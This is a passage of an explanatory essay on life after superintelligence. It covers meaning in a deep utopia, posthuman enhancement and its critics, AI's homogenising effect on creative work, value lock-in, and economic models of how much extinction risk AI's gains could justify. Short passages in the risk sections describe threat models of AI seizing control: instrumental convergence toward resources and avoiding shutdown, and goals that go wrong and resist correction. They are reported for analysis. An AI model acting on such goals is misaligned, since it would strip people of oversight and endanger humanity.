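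Hammerton reports that Bostrom accepts this difficulty. As Bostrom presents the theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. If machines can produce everything of value without human help, people in a deep utopia can't meet that condition. A woman might spend years looking for a cure, but if machines already had a better one, she would cure nobody who would otherwise have stayed ill.

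Bostrom replies that people could still be directed towards the good by loving and appreciating it. They would have more opportunities to do this than people have now, because there would be more good things to appreciate and fewer distractions. He asks why this shouldn't be enough. In his own theory, a life has meaning if it has a purpose that covers much of the person's life and comes from something beyond everyday concerns. Someone could have such a purpose without producing anything.

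A contemplative nun might spend most of her life praising a God who, she believes, needs nothing from her. Many people who don't share her religion would still say her life has meaning, which supports Bostrom's view. But she may also believe that her prayers help other people, and an atheist might think her life would have had more meaning if she had nursed the sick.

Love also normally involves being ready to act. Someone who claimed to love her neighbours but wouldn't cross the road to help them would be deceiving herself. People in Bostrom's utopia could be just as ready to help but never have the chance. That wouldn't make them worse people, any more than a lifeguard is a worse person because nobody got into trouble on her beach. Yet a lifeguard who saved ten swimmers seems to have done something with her life that the first lifeguard did not. Bostrom gives good reason to think that life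 in a deep utopia could have meaning, but not that it could have every kind of meaning people can find now.

### How much meaning would be worth giving up?

Bostrom also argues that pleasure, beauty and other goods might make up for any loss of meaning. Hammerton objects that this doesn't show that such lives would be good overall, because Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh different goods against each other. Bostrom also doesn't systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals.

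Bostrom could reply that he doesn't need exact weights if the gains are large enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone's life today scores 4 for meaning and 6 for everything else, while her life in utopia would score 1 and 30. Her present life is better overall only if a point of meaning is worth more than eight points of anything else. People who disagreed about whether it was worth one point or five could still agree that she would be better off in utopia.

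This works only if the goods can be added together. If pleasure is worth much less in a life without meaning, as praise is worth less to a writer who has paid for it, the extra pleasure might not make up for the loss. A hedonist would see no problem, since she counts only the pleasure, but an objective-list theorist would need an answer that Bostrom hasn't provided.

The reply is also more convincing for some people than for others. A man who is in constant pain and hates his job would gain a great deal and lose very little. A healthy nurse who loves her work already has many of the goods that Bostrom promises and would lose something she values highly, so whether she would be better off depends on how her gains weigh against that loss.

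### Is meaning tied to work?

Agatonović (2025) makes a more basic objection, that Bostrom overlooks how meaning and values in human life are "intrinsically tied to work". On this view, people have traditionally realised themselves through work, so a world that no longer needed it would take away a way of doing that as well as a way to fill the day.

The strength of this objection depends on what counts as work. If work includes any serious effort towards a goal, people in Bostrom's utopia could still work, for example by learning the violin or training for a marathon. If work means a paid job, the objection is hard to believe, because it implies that someone too disabled to have a job could find no meaning in her friendships, her faith or her children.

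The most plausible version concerns work that meets other people's needs. Lederman finds a similar idea in Karl Marx's 1844 notebooks, where people fully realise their nature by producing what others need and coming to recognise themselves in one another. Lederman agrees that serving others is good in itself and that its disappearance would be a real loss. Bostrom's remedies can't fully replace it, because nobody would need a doctor to save their life, even if people may still need their friends to keep promises.

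Lederman still thinks a world without necessary work could be better overall. Much of the work people do now is bad for them. In 2021, Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in China, wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" about giving up his job to read, cycle and do as he pleased, and many overworked young people identified with it. Lederman also argues that it would be narcissistic to regret the end of disease and suffering because it took away one's chance to be a hero. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we should preserve hardship to give life meaning, but the nurse might still lose something.

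Lederman expects to grieve for necessary work even if its disappearance is for the best. He compares this loss to that of the dialects in the Italian valley where his wife grew up, which have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts and names for every short stretch of the path to the summer pastures. Young people drive up too fast to use the names. Even the old don't want to return to the days when they couldn't be sure of a meal, but they can still be sad that the words are dying out. Lederman thinks children who grew up without necessary work would know how to live without it, but he isn't sure he could learn to.

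## Would the range of possible human lives grow or shrink?

Large social changes usually make some ways of life possible and rule out others. In the valley where Lederman's wife grew up, for example, hardly anyone could now live as their great-grandparents did, but a girl born there today can become a pilot or a heart surgeon, which her great-grandmother could not. Optimists expect the singularity to make far more ways of life possible than it rules out, including kinds of thought and feeling that no human can have now. Critics reply that the ways of life it would rule out are worth keeping, or that people with endless options may still end up living in much the same way.

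### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any human can now reach without new technology. The general capacities he means are staying healthy, thinking and feeling. Thinking includes appreciating music and jokes, and feeling includes responding well to other people. A woman who was as fit at 170 as she was at 25 would be posthuman even if her mind had hardly changed.

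He imagines the change happening in stages. At first, a person's knee stops hurting, she remembers names more easily, and she gives up some television time for a jazz band. By her 170th birthday, she speaks a language that grew out of English and can express thoughts that unaltered humans couldn't have. She plays games that combine dance, humour and virtual reality, and enjoys them more than anything she did in her first hundred years.

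Bostrom argues that people who have a lot of some capacity tend to want more of it. Gifted musicians often work harder at music than people with no ear for it, and most healthy old people want another year. He thinks it would be odd if the benefits stopped exactly at the top of the present human range. He admits that his evidence about gifted people is anecdotal, and that some may be gifted because they wanted the ability so much. People's stated wishes are also unreliable. In one survey he cites, 27% wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said it would be worth living that long even if they had to diet, exercise and avoid alcohol and stress.

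His other main argument is that humans have explored little of the range of possible lives. Posthumans could live every kind of life that is possible with eighty years and a human brain, and many others. He compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and suggests that so much land probably contains something valuable.

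A larger range of possible lives probably includes better ones, but it also includes more terrible ones, and Bostrom agrees that some posthuman lives would be wretched. The size of the range is therefore a good reason to explore it, but not to move everyone there. A tribe exploring new land could send scouts who would come home and report, but someone with a rebuilt mind might not be able to return to her old one, and her neighbours might not understand her report. Bostrom claims only that becoming posthuman *could* be good for most people, and sets aside the risks, the costs and the effects on society.

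### Human nature and authorship

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama set out the best-known case against this future in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He thinks equal rights depend on human nature, which he defines as the traits that are typical of the species and come from genes more than from upbringing. In his view, people differ in strength, wealth and talent but share an essence, "Factor X", that entitles them all to the same basic respect. If some families bought much greater abilities for their children, those children might stop seeing everyone else as equals. In a 2004 essay, he added that our good traits depend on our bad ones, so people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either.

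*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) argues for an idea of dignity broad enough to include many posthumans. This answers the moral part of Fukuyama's argument, since a being could deserve respect without having a typical human genome. But the political part remains, because posthumans might not respect humans in return, and humans would have little power to make them do so.

In *The Future of Human Nature*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas fears that a genetically altered child would be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life or to regard her parents as equals. A girl whose parents make her take piano lessons can argue with them, and can sell the piano when she grows up. If they choose her genes to make her musical, they make the decision before she exists to object, and she can't undo it later.

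An unaltered girl doesn't choose her genes either. Habermas would reply that living with chance is different from living with someone else's plan. This is persuasive when the plan is narrow, as with parents who want a concert pianist, but much less so when they choose a better memory or a stronger heart, which would help their daughter in almost any life she picked. The objection also doesn't apply to an adult who decides to alter herself.

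### Life as a gift

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objects to the attitude behind enhancing children more than to its effects on them. In "The Case against Perfection" (2004), he argues that parents should accept their children as gifts and be "open to the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William F. May. He thinks parents who design their children lose this openness, and that everyone then becomes responsible for things that used to be luck. For example, a coach might one day blame a basketball player for being too short, just as coaches now blame players for standing in the wrong place.

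Sandel also thinks that seeing talent as luck makes people more generous. A rich surgeon who knows she could easily have been born without steady hands has a reason to help people who were born without them. If people came to think of their abilities as their own doing, they might feel they owed the unlucky nothing. But this prediction about behavior could be wrong. If a government gave everyone the same enhancements, people might feel they owed their talents to one another.

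Sandel accepts medicine because he thinks healing restores natural functions and so respects life as a gift. A cure for ageing would test this view, since ageing is natural but is also the main cause of most of the diseases he would let doctors treat.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) presents a Catholic version of the argument, in which intelligence is a gift from God that people should use to seek the truth and care for the world. It argues that AI performs tasks but doesn't think, and that human intelligence involves the whole person: the body, relationships, a personal history and the ability to "savor" what is true, good and beautiful. The note welcomes science and technology, but reports the fear that superintelligence might one day "eclipse the human person".

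Much of this is compatible with Bostrom's view. He too wants people to savour things more deeply, and he points out that many religious believers already hope for a radical transformation after death. The note counts more clearly against anyone who thinks a mind is better just because it does more tasks faster, or who would give up the body altogether. The note may be right that machines don't think, but we can't infer from this whether people living among them would have fewer good lives to choose from.

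Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, has focused more on power. He signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's letter on industrial workers. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he warns that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. People who don't believe in God or in gifts can share this fear.

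### Keeping what people already value

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he argues that people value achievements partly because they can imagine themselves in the achiever's place. Someone who jogs on Sundays has some idea of what a marathon champion goes through. If engineers rebuilt a runner to finish a marathon in ten minutes, joggers could no longer identify with her, and she might no longer care about the things that made her start running.

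Bostrom replies that people change at least as much when they grow up, which is also one of the replies to Williams. Agar doubts that a person's later approval settles the matter. His example is the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with contented copies. The copies recommend the change, but their recommendation doesn't give anyone a reason to go to sleep and let it happen.

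Becoming posthuman needn't involve being copied. Bostrom thinks a person could survive the change if it was gradual, she chose each step, and she kept her memories, her old abilities and many of her relationships. Agar's argument is much weaker against this kind of change. It still has some force, because a long series of attractive steps can lead to an outcome she would have refused at the start. She might also leave people behind. Bostrom imagines a Mr Bloggs so devoted to his wife that becoming posthuman could be bad for him if she strongly wanted him to stay human.

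In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a kind of conservatism, a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He had used the same eraser for decades and wouldn't have exchanged it for a better one. He thinks someone who would swap any painting for a slightly finer one values the beauty in paintings but not any particular painting. He accepted that this kind of conservative gives up some value to keep existing valuable things. The bias has limits, as the review of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* notes, so a large enough improvement could outweigh it.

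Philosophers disagree about what explains the bias. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) thinks people become attached to things in their lives and suffer when they lose them. If that is the whole explanation, the reason to keep old ways of living fades as the people attached to them die. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) shows that someone who wants only to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's history as part of its value. A perfect copy of a medieval cathedral would then be worth less than the original.

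Cohen's view gives a reason to keep human lives going even if posthuman lives would be better. In *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) develop an objection to enhancement based on this view, but conclude that it doesn't justify a sweeping ban. Some enhancements, such as a drug that protected an old man's memories, would help to preserve what people value. The objection also applies only when something new replaces something old, so it wouldn't count against posthumans living beside humans who had chosen to stay as they were.

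### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that much of the opposition to enhancement comes from the same status quo bias that may make people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. In one experiment they describe, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had, although the items had been assigned at random.

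Their test applies to someone who thinks it would be bad to increase something, such as human intelligence. If she also thinks it would be bad to reduce it, she believes that the present amount is better than a little more or a little less. Only a few of the many possible amounts can have this property, so she should explain why ours is one of them. If she can't, she has reason to suspect that she is biased.

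Fukuyama thinks it would be dangerous to make people less jealous, but he presumably wouldn't want to make them more so. Evolution hasn't necessarily given us the right amount of jealousy, because it favours traits that helped our ancestors have surviving children, which may include traits that make people miserable. A better defence of his view is that our emotions depend on each other in ways nobody understands, so any change is risky. Bostrom and Ord reply that unknown effects can be good as well as bad, so the risk counts against the change only if the likely harms are greater than the likely gains.

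They also offer a double version of the test, which takes such risks into account. Suppose a pollutant is about to make everyone more jealous, and a safe, permanent treatment would cancel the effect. Most people would take it. Years later, the pollutant starts to disappear. Because the treatment is permanent, everyone will end up less jealous than people are today. Should they put the pollutant back? If not, it is hard to see why the treatment would have been a mistake in a world without the pollutant. Fukuyama might want to put it back if he saw marriages and friendships cooling, but he would be relying on evidence he doesn't have now.

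The test doesn't favour every change. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace their clothes and doorways. But the test does pose a problem for the US President's Council on Bioethics, whose members included Fukuyama and Sandel. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the Council worried about much longer lives, but denied both that it wanted shorter ones and that the present lifespan is ideal.

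Several of the objections survive:

- Sandel seems to think parents already control their children too much, so he would welcome a change in the other direction. Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass.
- Habermas objects to one person's designing another, whatever the results. The test only checks judgements about results.
- Agar is worried about very large changes, for which Bostrom and Ord say the test is less decisive. Even if a little more intelligence would be good, a thousand times more might not be. The same goes for Fukuyama's fear of a vast gap between groups.
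- Cohen denies that people should always exchange a good thing for a better one, which the test takes for granted.

Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* goes further than Cohen's other defenders and argues that a bias towards the status quo can be fully rational. His opening example is New Coke, the sweeter drink that replaced the original Coca-Cola in 1985. Many tasters had preferred it in blind trials, but customers complained so loudly that the company brought the old drink back within three months. Those customers may have been confused about what they liked, or they may have liked Coca-Cola itself and not just whatever tasted best.

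The surviving objections mostly apply to changes that people impose on others or that cannot be reversed. None of them shows that an adult would be wrong to lengthen her own life or improve her own mind. Whether the range of human lives grows therefore depends a good deal on whether people would choose differently from each other and whether they could refuse the changes.

### Does AI make people's work more alike?

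Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, and others could ask GPT-4 for one idea or up to five. Readers who didn't know which writers had AI help rated the stories by those offered up to five ideas about 8% more novel than the stories by people working alone. The less creative writers gained most. But the stories that began with AI ideas were roughly a tenth more similar to each other, so each writer had a reason to use the AI even though it made the collection as a whole less varied.

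The effect can be much larger. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed experiments in which people brainstormed with or without ChatGPT. When people were asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, 94% of the ChatGPT group's ideas overlapped with other ideas from that group, and nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

Using a different model may not add much variety. When Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all the answers described time as a river or a weaver.

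The models also pull people's writing towards some cultures more than others. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as their favourite food, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made Indians write more like Americans. An Indian who typed "S" to begin the name of the film star Shah Rukh Khan might be offered "Shaquille O'Neal" or "Scarlett Johansson" instead.

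AI may also be narrowing the range of topics that scientists study. In a January 2026 *Nature* paper, Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41 million research papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics almost 5% narrower, probably because AI works best where there is plenty of data. Much of that AI was older than chatbots, so the finding may not apply to newer tools. AI also may not have caused the narrowing, because ambitious scientists may be more likely both to adopt AI and to crowd into fashionable fields.

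Some evidence points the other way. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed more than 800 people ideas from earlier participants, sometimes mixed with ideas from ChatGPT. When many of the ideas came from AI, the collection as a whole became more varied, although individual ideas didn't become more creative. Professional Go players also tried more new moves after machines began to beat them. Go programs may have had this effect because they found moves people didn't usually play, whereas a chatbot usually offers the most likely answer.

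These studies measured stories, toys and research topics, and lives are harder to compare. An AI could make lives more varied by helping a teenager in a remote village learn the lute or find the forty other people who share her interest. But a model that advised a billion people on whom to marry and what to study might also nudge them all in the same direction without anyone noticing, since each person would see only her own good advice. Companies could train models to give more varied answers, but they have little reason to when each customer is satisfied with the answer she gets.

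### Could people opt out, like the Amish?

More than 400,000 Amish live in North America, and their number doubles about every twenty years. They show that a large group can refuse much of modern technology for generations while living next to people who accept it.

They accept some new technologies and refuse others. Each church district, usually twenty to forty families, has its own rules, which its baptised members reaffirm twice a year. When something new appears, they ask how it would affect the community. Many districts forbid a telephone in the house, since neighbours might stop visiting, but let several families share one in a shed. Members may ride in a car but not own one, because a family with a car could easily live and work far from its neighbours. Some groups use solar panels but don't connect to the public grid. Because the whole district follows the rules, nobody falls behind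 the neighbours by obeying them. A shared rule of this kind might have let the students who disliked TikTok escape their trap.

About 85% or more of Amish children eventually join the church. Their parents' way of life must suit many of them, but leaving is also hard. Most finish school at about fourteen, and their families may shun them if they leave after baptism.

The Amish also rely on outsiders' tolerance. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that they could take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and Congress has excused many of them from Social Security. They sell furniture and vegetables to their neighbours, use modern hospitals, and refuse military service in a country whose army protects them. As land has become more expensive, many have given up farming for carpentry or factory work.

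A community that wanted to stay human after the singularity would need similar help: land that richer machine-run businesses might want, customers for its goods or an income from elsewhere, and neighbours who chose to leave it alone. A very rich society could easily provide all this, but it might stop doing so if humans were gradually disempowered. No community could opt out of a disaster that affected the whole planet.

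Children make opting out harder to defend. In the 1972 case, Justice William O. Douglas objected that the Court should have considered what the children wanted. Missing a cure for ageing would be a much greater loss than missing high school. If parents refused it for their daughter, she might die at 85 when she could have lived for centuries. Society could reasonably insist on letting her decide when she was old enough. But if the treatment were available to every eighteen-year-old, the community might lose most of its young people by their own choice, and the way of life Cohen would want to protect could disappear.

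### Lock-in and the better futures nobody reaches

People have usually been able to change bad arrangements eventually, because dictators die, empires lose wars, and children reject their parents' beliefs. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argue that advanced AI could, for the first time, make lock-in possible, meaning a state of the world or a set of values that can no longer be changed once established. An institution could store its founding values in digital minds that never age, keep many copies, and compare them regularly so that errors in one didn't spread. If it could also defeat every rival, it might last as long as civilisation.

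Lock-in could protect variety if it preserved every community's right to live in its own way. But it would also preserve our mistakes, probably including some we don't recognize. If the rulers of 1700 had been able to fix their values permanently, slavery might still be legal across much of the world, and few of those rulers would have seen what was wrong with that.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, builds on this worry. In the opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, he separates two ways to improve the future, which he calls Surviving and Flourishing. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, express the idea as a product:

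value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, and F is how good the future would be on average if we did avoid one, as a percentage of the best we could achieve. If S is 80% and F is 10%, the future is worth 8% of the best. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise that to 10%. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would have the same effect, and it sounds much less ambitious.

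The argument depends on F being low. MacAskill says in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that if we survive, we will probably get only a small fraction of the value we could have had. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defends this claim by arguing that a great future is a narrow target, and that even a society with abundance for everyone could contain a moral catastrophe. For example, it might be free, rich and peaceful for humans while mistreating vast numbers of digital minds that could suffer.

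They also suggest that the value of a future may depend on several factors multiplied together. Suppose a future scores 60% on each of five factors, such as freedom, happiness and the treatment of other minds. It would achieve 60% of the possible value if the scores were averaged, but less than 8% if they were multiplied, because a low score on one factor reduces the value of the others.

Many people don't value the future this way. Someone may think that a world of healthy, free and happy people is already close to the best, and that filling more galaxies with them would add little. For her, F might be 80% or more, and survival would matter most. On the person-affecting view, missing out on a better future that would have contained different people is hardly a loss to anyone. The claim that we would fall far short of the best also assumes a single scale on which to compare, say, an Amish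 farm with a posthuman orchestra. Bostrom leaves open whether every pair of lives can be compared this way.

MacAskill admits that it is much less clear how to raise F than how to reduce the risk of extinction. He wants humanity to reach what he calls "viatopia", an intermediate state from which it could still find its way to a very good future, rather than choose the best future now and aim at it. Such a state would presumably preserve many ways of living, since nobody can learn which are best if most have disappeared. It would also need a rule to stop any one group from imposing its own view of how to live on everyone else, and that rule would itself have to be very hard to change.

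## How much risk of extinction could the gains justify?

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%. The average was higher, about 16%, because some researchers gave very high numbers.

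In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts debated such risks with "superforecasters", people unusually good at predicting world events. After months of discussion, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Both studies predate AI agents that can work alone for hours, so opinion may have changed.

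Well-known individuals disagree far more. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on the kind of AI now in use. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists Hinton's estimate as 50%, Bengio's as 20% and LeCun's as less than 0.01%. It puts Amodei's at 10 to 25% and that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI, above 95%. Most of these figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and the people on it weren't all answering the same question.

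### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Grace's question included permanent disempowerment, while the tournament's covered only extinction before 2100. In a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group of worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.12%. When the researchers asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Many of the sceptics apparently thought AI could become very dangerous, but not so soon.

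AI experts also disagree about what AI is. The 111 surveyed by Severin Field (2025) fell roughly into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know least about such arguments. They may be less worried because they don't know the arguments, or they may not have read about the danger because they already thought it was remote.

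Small differences can also build up over several steps. Growiec and Prettner give the probability of disaster as

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that people build AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over the main decisions. Its goals may conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), or they may begin well but later go wrong and prove impossible to correct (p₄). Setting all four at 20% gives a total probability of 1.4%, while 50% gives 19% and 80% gives 61%.

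A person deciding whether to build such a machine needs to know the risk if people build it, which can be much higher than the overall risk. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone will build it, and a 5% chance overall that it will destroy us, she must think that building it carries a 25% risk.

No one can check these guesses against past cases, so economists have instead asked how large a risk would be worth taking.

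### Trading growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but might kill everyone in any year it runs. Society chooses how many years to run it, then switches it off and keeps the wealth. To simplify the math, Jones applies all the growth and risk at the start.

Call the growth rate g, the yearly risk δ, and the number of years T. A person who begins with consumption c₀ ends up with c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT). Let u(c) be how good a year of life is at that level of consumption, with death counting as zero. Society then wants to make this as large as possible:

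e^(−δT) × u(c)

Another year of AI adds gc dollars to each person's consumption. If an extra dollar adds u′(c) to her wellbeing, the gain is g × c × u′(c). The cost is a chance δ of losing everything, or δ × u(c). Society should stop when the cost catches up with the gain, which happens when

u(c) ÷ [c × u′(c)] = g ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Jones divides this by the 40 years a typical 40-year-old might have left, which gives $250,000 a year, about six times the average American's annual consumption of $40,000.

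The left side therefore starts at 6. If the risk is 1% a year, the right side is 10, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If the risk is 2%, the right side is 5, which is already less than 6, so society should never switch the AI on. Society should switch it on only if the risk is below about 1.7% a year. Jones says that his 1% and 2% are "completely made up", and nobody can estimate the real risk precisely enough to say whether it is above or below 1.7%.

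How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, much as it does in the happiness surveys. The value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c/c₀), so reaching 10 requires consumption to grow about 55-fold (e⁴), which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

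Economists use a coefficient, γ, to describe how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1. At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. The average American already has a utility of 6, and no amount of money could raise it above 7. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. In this case, society runs the AI for four and a half years and accepts a 4% risk of extinction.

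The one-in-three figure is a poor guide to how much risk we should take, because it assumes logarithmic utility. The happiness surveys favour the logarithmic curve, but they include hardly anyone with an income in the millions, and a 55-fold rise would give the average American $2.2 million a year to spend. Studies of how people save and take risks usually suggest a coefficient above 1. Logarithmic utility also implies that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth, which Jones himself finds unappealing.

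Poorer people have more to gain. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only two and a half times her own consumption, since 7 × 0.5 − 1 = 2.5. Even at a risk of 2% a year, she would want to run the AI for more than five years, accepting about a 10% chance of extinction, while the average American would not want to run it at all.

Jones's first model also assumes that the economy doesn't grow without AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, allows for ordinary growth of 2% a year. In one case this cuts the best length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15, and in another it makes it best not to use AI at all.

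### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth of 2% a year and a death rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Society now chooses once, either to do without AI or to adopt it permanently, and all the risk of extinction comes at the moment of adoption. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth, 100-year lives | 10% growth, 200-year lives | Infinite wealth, 100-year lives | Infinite wealth, 200-year lives |
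|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2, even infinite wealth would justify only a 7% risk of extinction. It would raise utility from 6 to 7, and a person would accept at most a one-in-seven risk, or about 14%, for that gain. Ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same gain without the danger, which halves the acceptable risk.

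Doubling the length of life has a much larger effect. Jones explains that a lower death rate is "in the same units" as a risk of extinction, because both are about whether people are alive. As people get more of each, extra years of life also lose value more slowly than extra cars.

Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and people have a 1% chance of dying each year. Together, these rates make a steady life worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years. If AI halves the death rate, the value rises to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. The gamble is then worth taking if the risk of extinction is below 25%, and the extra wealth raises that limit by a few percentage points.

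When Jones discounts the future much less, the limit rises above 90%. This is partly because he assumes a fixed birth rate, so the population grows faster when people live longer. Someone who holds the person-affecting view wouldn't count those extra people as a benefit. In another of his examples, with the same number of births each year and no discounting, doubling people's lifespan justifies an extinction risk of up to 50%.

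Except on the logarithmic curve, most of the case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on forecasts that AI will help people live longer. If AI makes people rich but doesn't lengthen their lives, the limit at γ = 2 falls from 29% to about 5%. The limit would also fall if medicine could lengthen life as much without superintelligence.

Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying. He recognises that many people would disagree. If 10% of the population died, the survivors could mourn the dead and have children, and their languages and traditions would continue.

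### A limit of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner ask almost the same question as Jones but reach a much more cautious answer. In their main case, AI raises growth to 30% a year, society discounts the future by 3% a year, and the coefficient is 1.5. They find that society should build the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. With logarithmic utility, the limit is 45%. With a coefficient of 2, the limit is roughly one in 87,000, about 6,000 times smaller than Jones's limit for infinite wealth at the same coefficient.

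The gap comes mainly from how rich Growiec and Prettner assume people already are. They measure consumption as a multiple of the least a person needs to survive, and their results fit a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. People that rich would hardly notice more money, so almost any risk would be too much. At a coefficient of 1.5, they would value a year of life at about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for the average American. Jones values it at six years of consumption, or $250,000. Using Jones's value in Growiec and Prettner's formula raises their limit from 0.28% to about 16%.

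They also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction, but only later. In their main case, society should accept such an AI if extinction comes at least 196 years after it takes over. This strange result comes from discounting the future at 3% a year, which gives everything after year 196 only about 0.28% of the future's total weight. Losing it therefore counts for no more than a 0.28% chance of dying now. Few people would think it right to sacrifice everyone born after that date so that earlier generations could be rich.

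Growiec and Prettner's most useful addition to Jones's work is a danger that continues after a successful launch. An AI might pursue good goals for fifty years, then keep following a plan after circumstances had made it deadly. They also model a risk that rises as the economy grows and that nobody acts to reduce. In that case, with a coefficient of 1.5, society should essentially never build the AI. If the risk works like this, people who survive the first day will still know little about whether they made the right choice.

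They concede that AI would look better if it reduced other risks of death, but argue that it can't reduce the other risks of extinction by much, because humanity could probably last for hundreds of thousands of years without it. This doesn't answer Jones, whose figures include ordinary deaths from cancer and heart disease. Without better medicine, hardly anyone now alive will live another hundred years, even if humanity survives.

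Growiec and Prettner calculate that, even with logarithmic utility, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. That is less extreme than it sounds, because at 30% growth, consumption would be only seven years behind where it would otherwise have been. The first few years would still be very hard, since people would have to live on an eighth of what they could otherwise spend.

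*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head. So even someone who would accept a risk of several per cent to get AI's benefits has good reason to spend heavily on reducing it.

### Bostrom's go/no-go rule

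Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life rather than money. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a healthy person who refuses to play loses nothing. He instead compares humanity, in which about 170,000 people die every day, to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery, but without it the disease will kill him.

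His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If a person's chance of dying each year is always m, she can expect to live for 1/m more years. Multiplying this by a weight q for how good those years are gives her expected quality-adjusted life years. Suppose that m₀ and q₀ describe life without superintelligence, m₁ and q₁ describe life after a successful launch, and x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching is the better bet if

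(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀

which means that

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between world life expectancy and the median age. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If those years are as good as years are now, the limit on the risk of extinction is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

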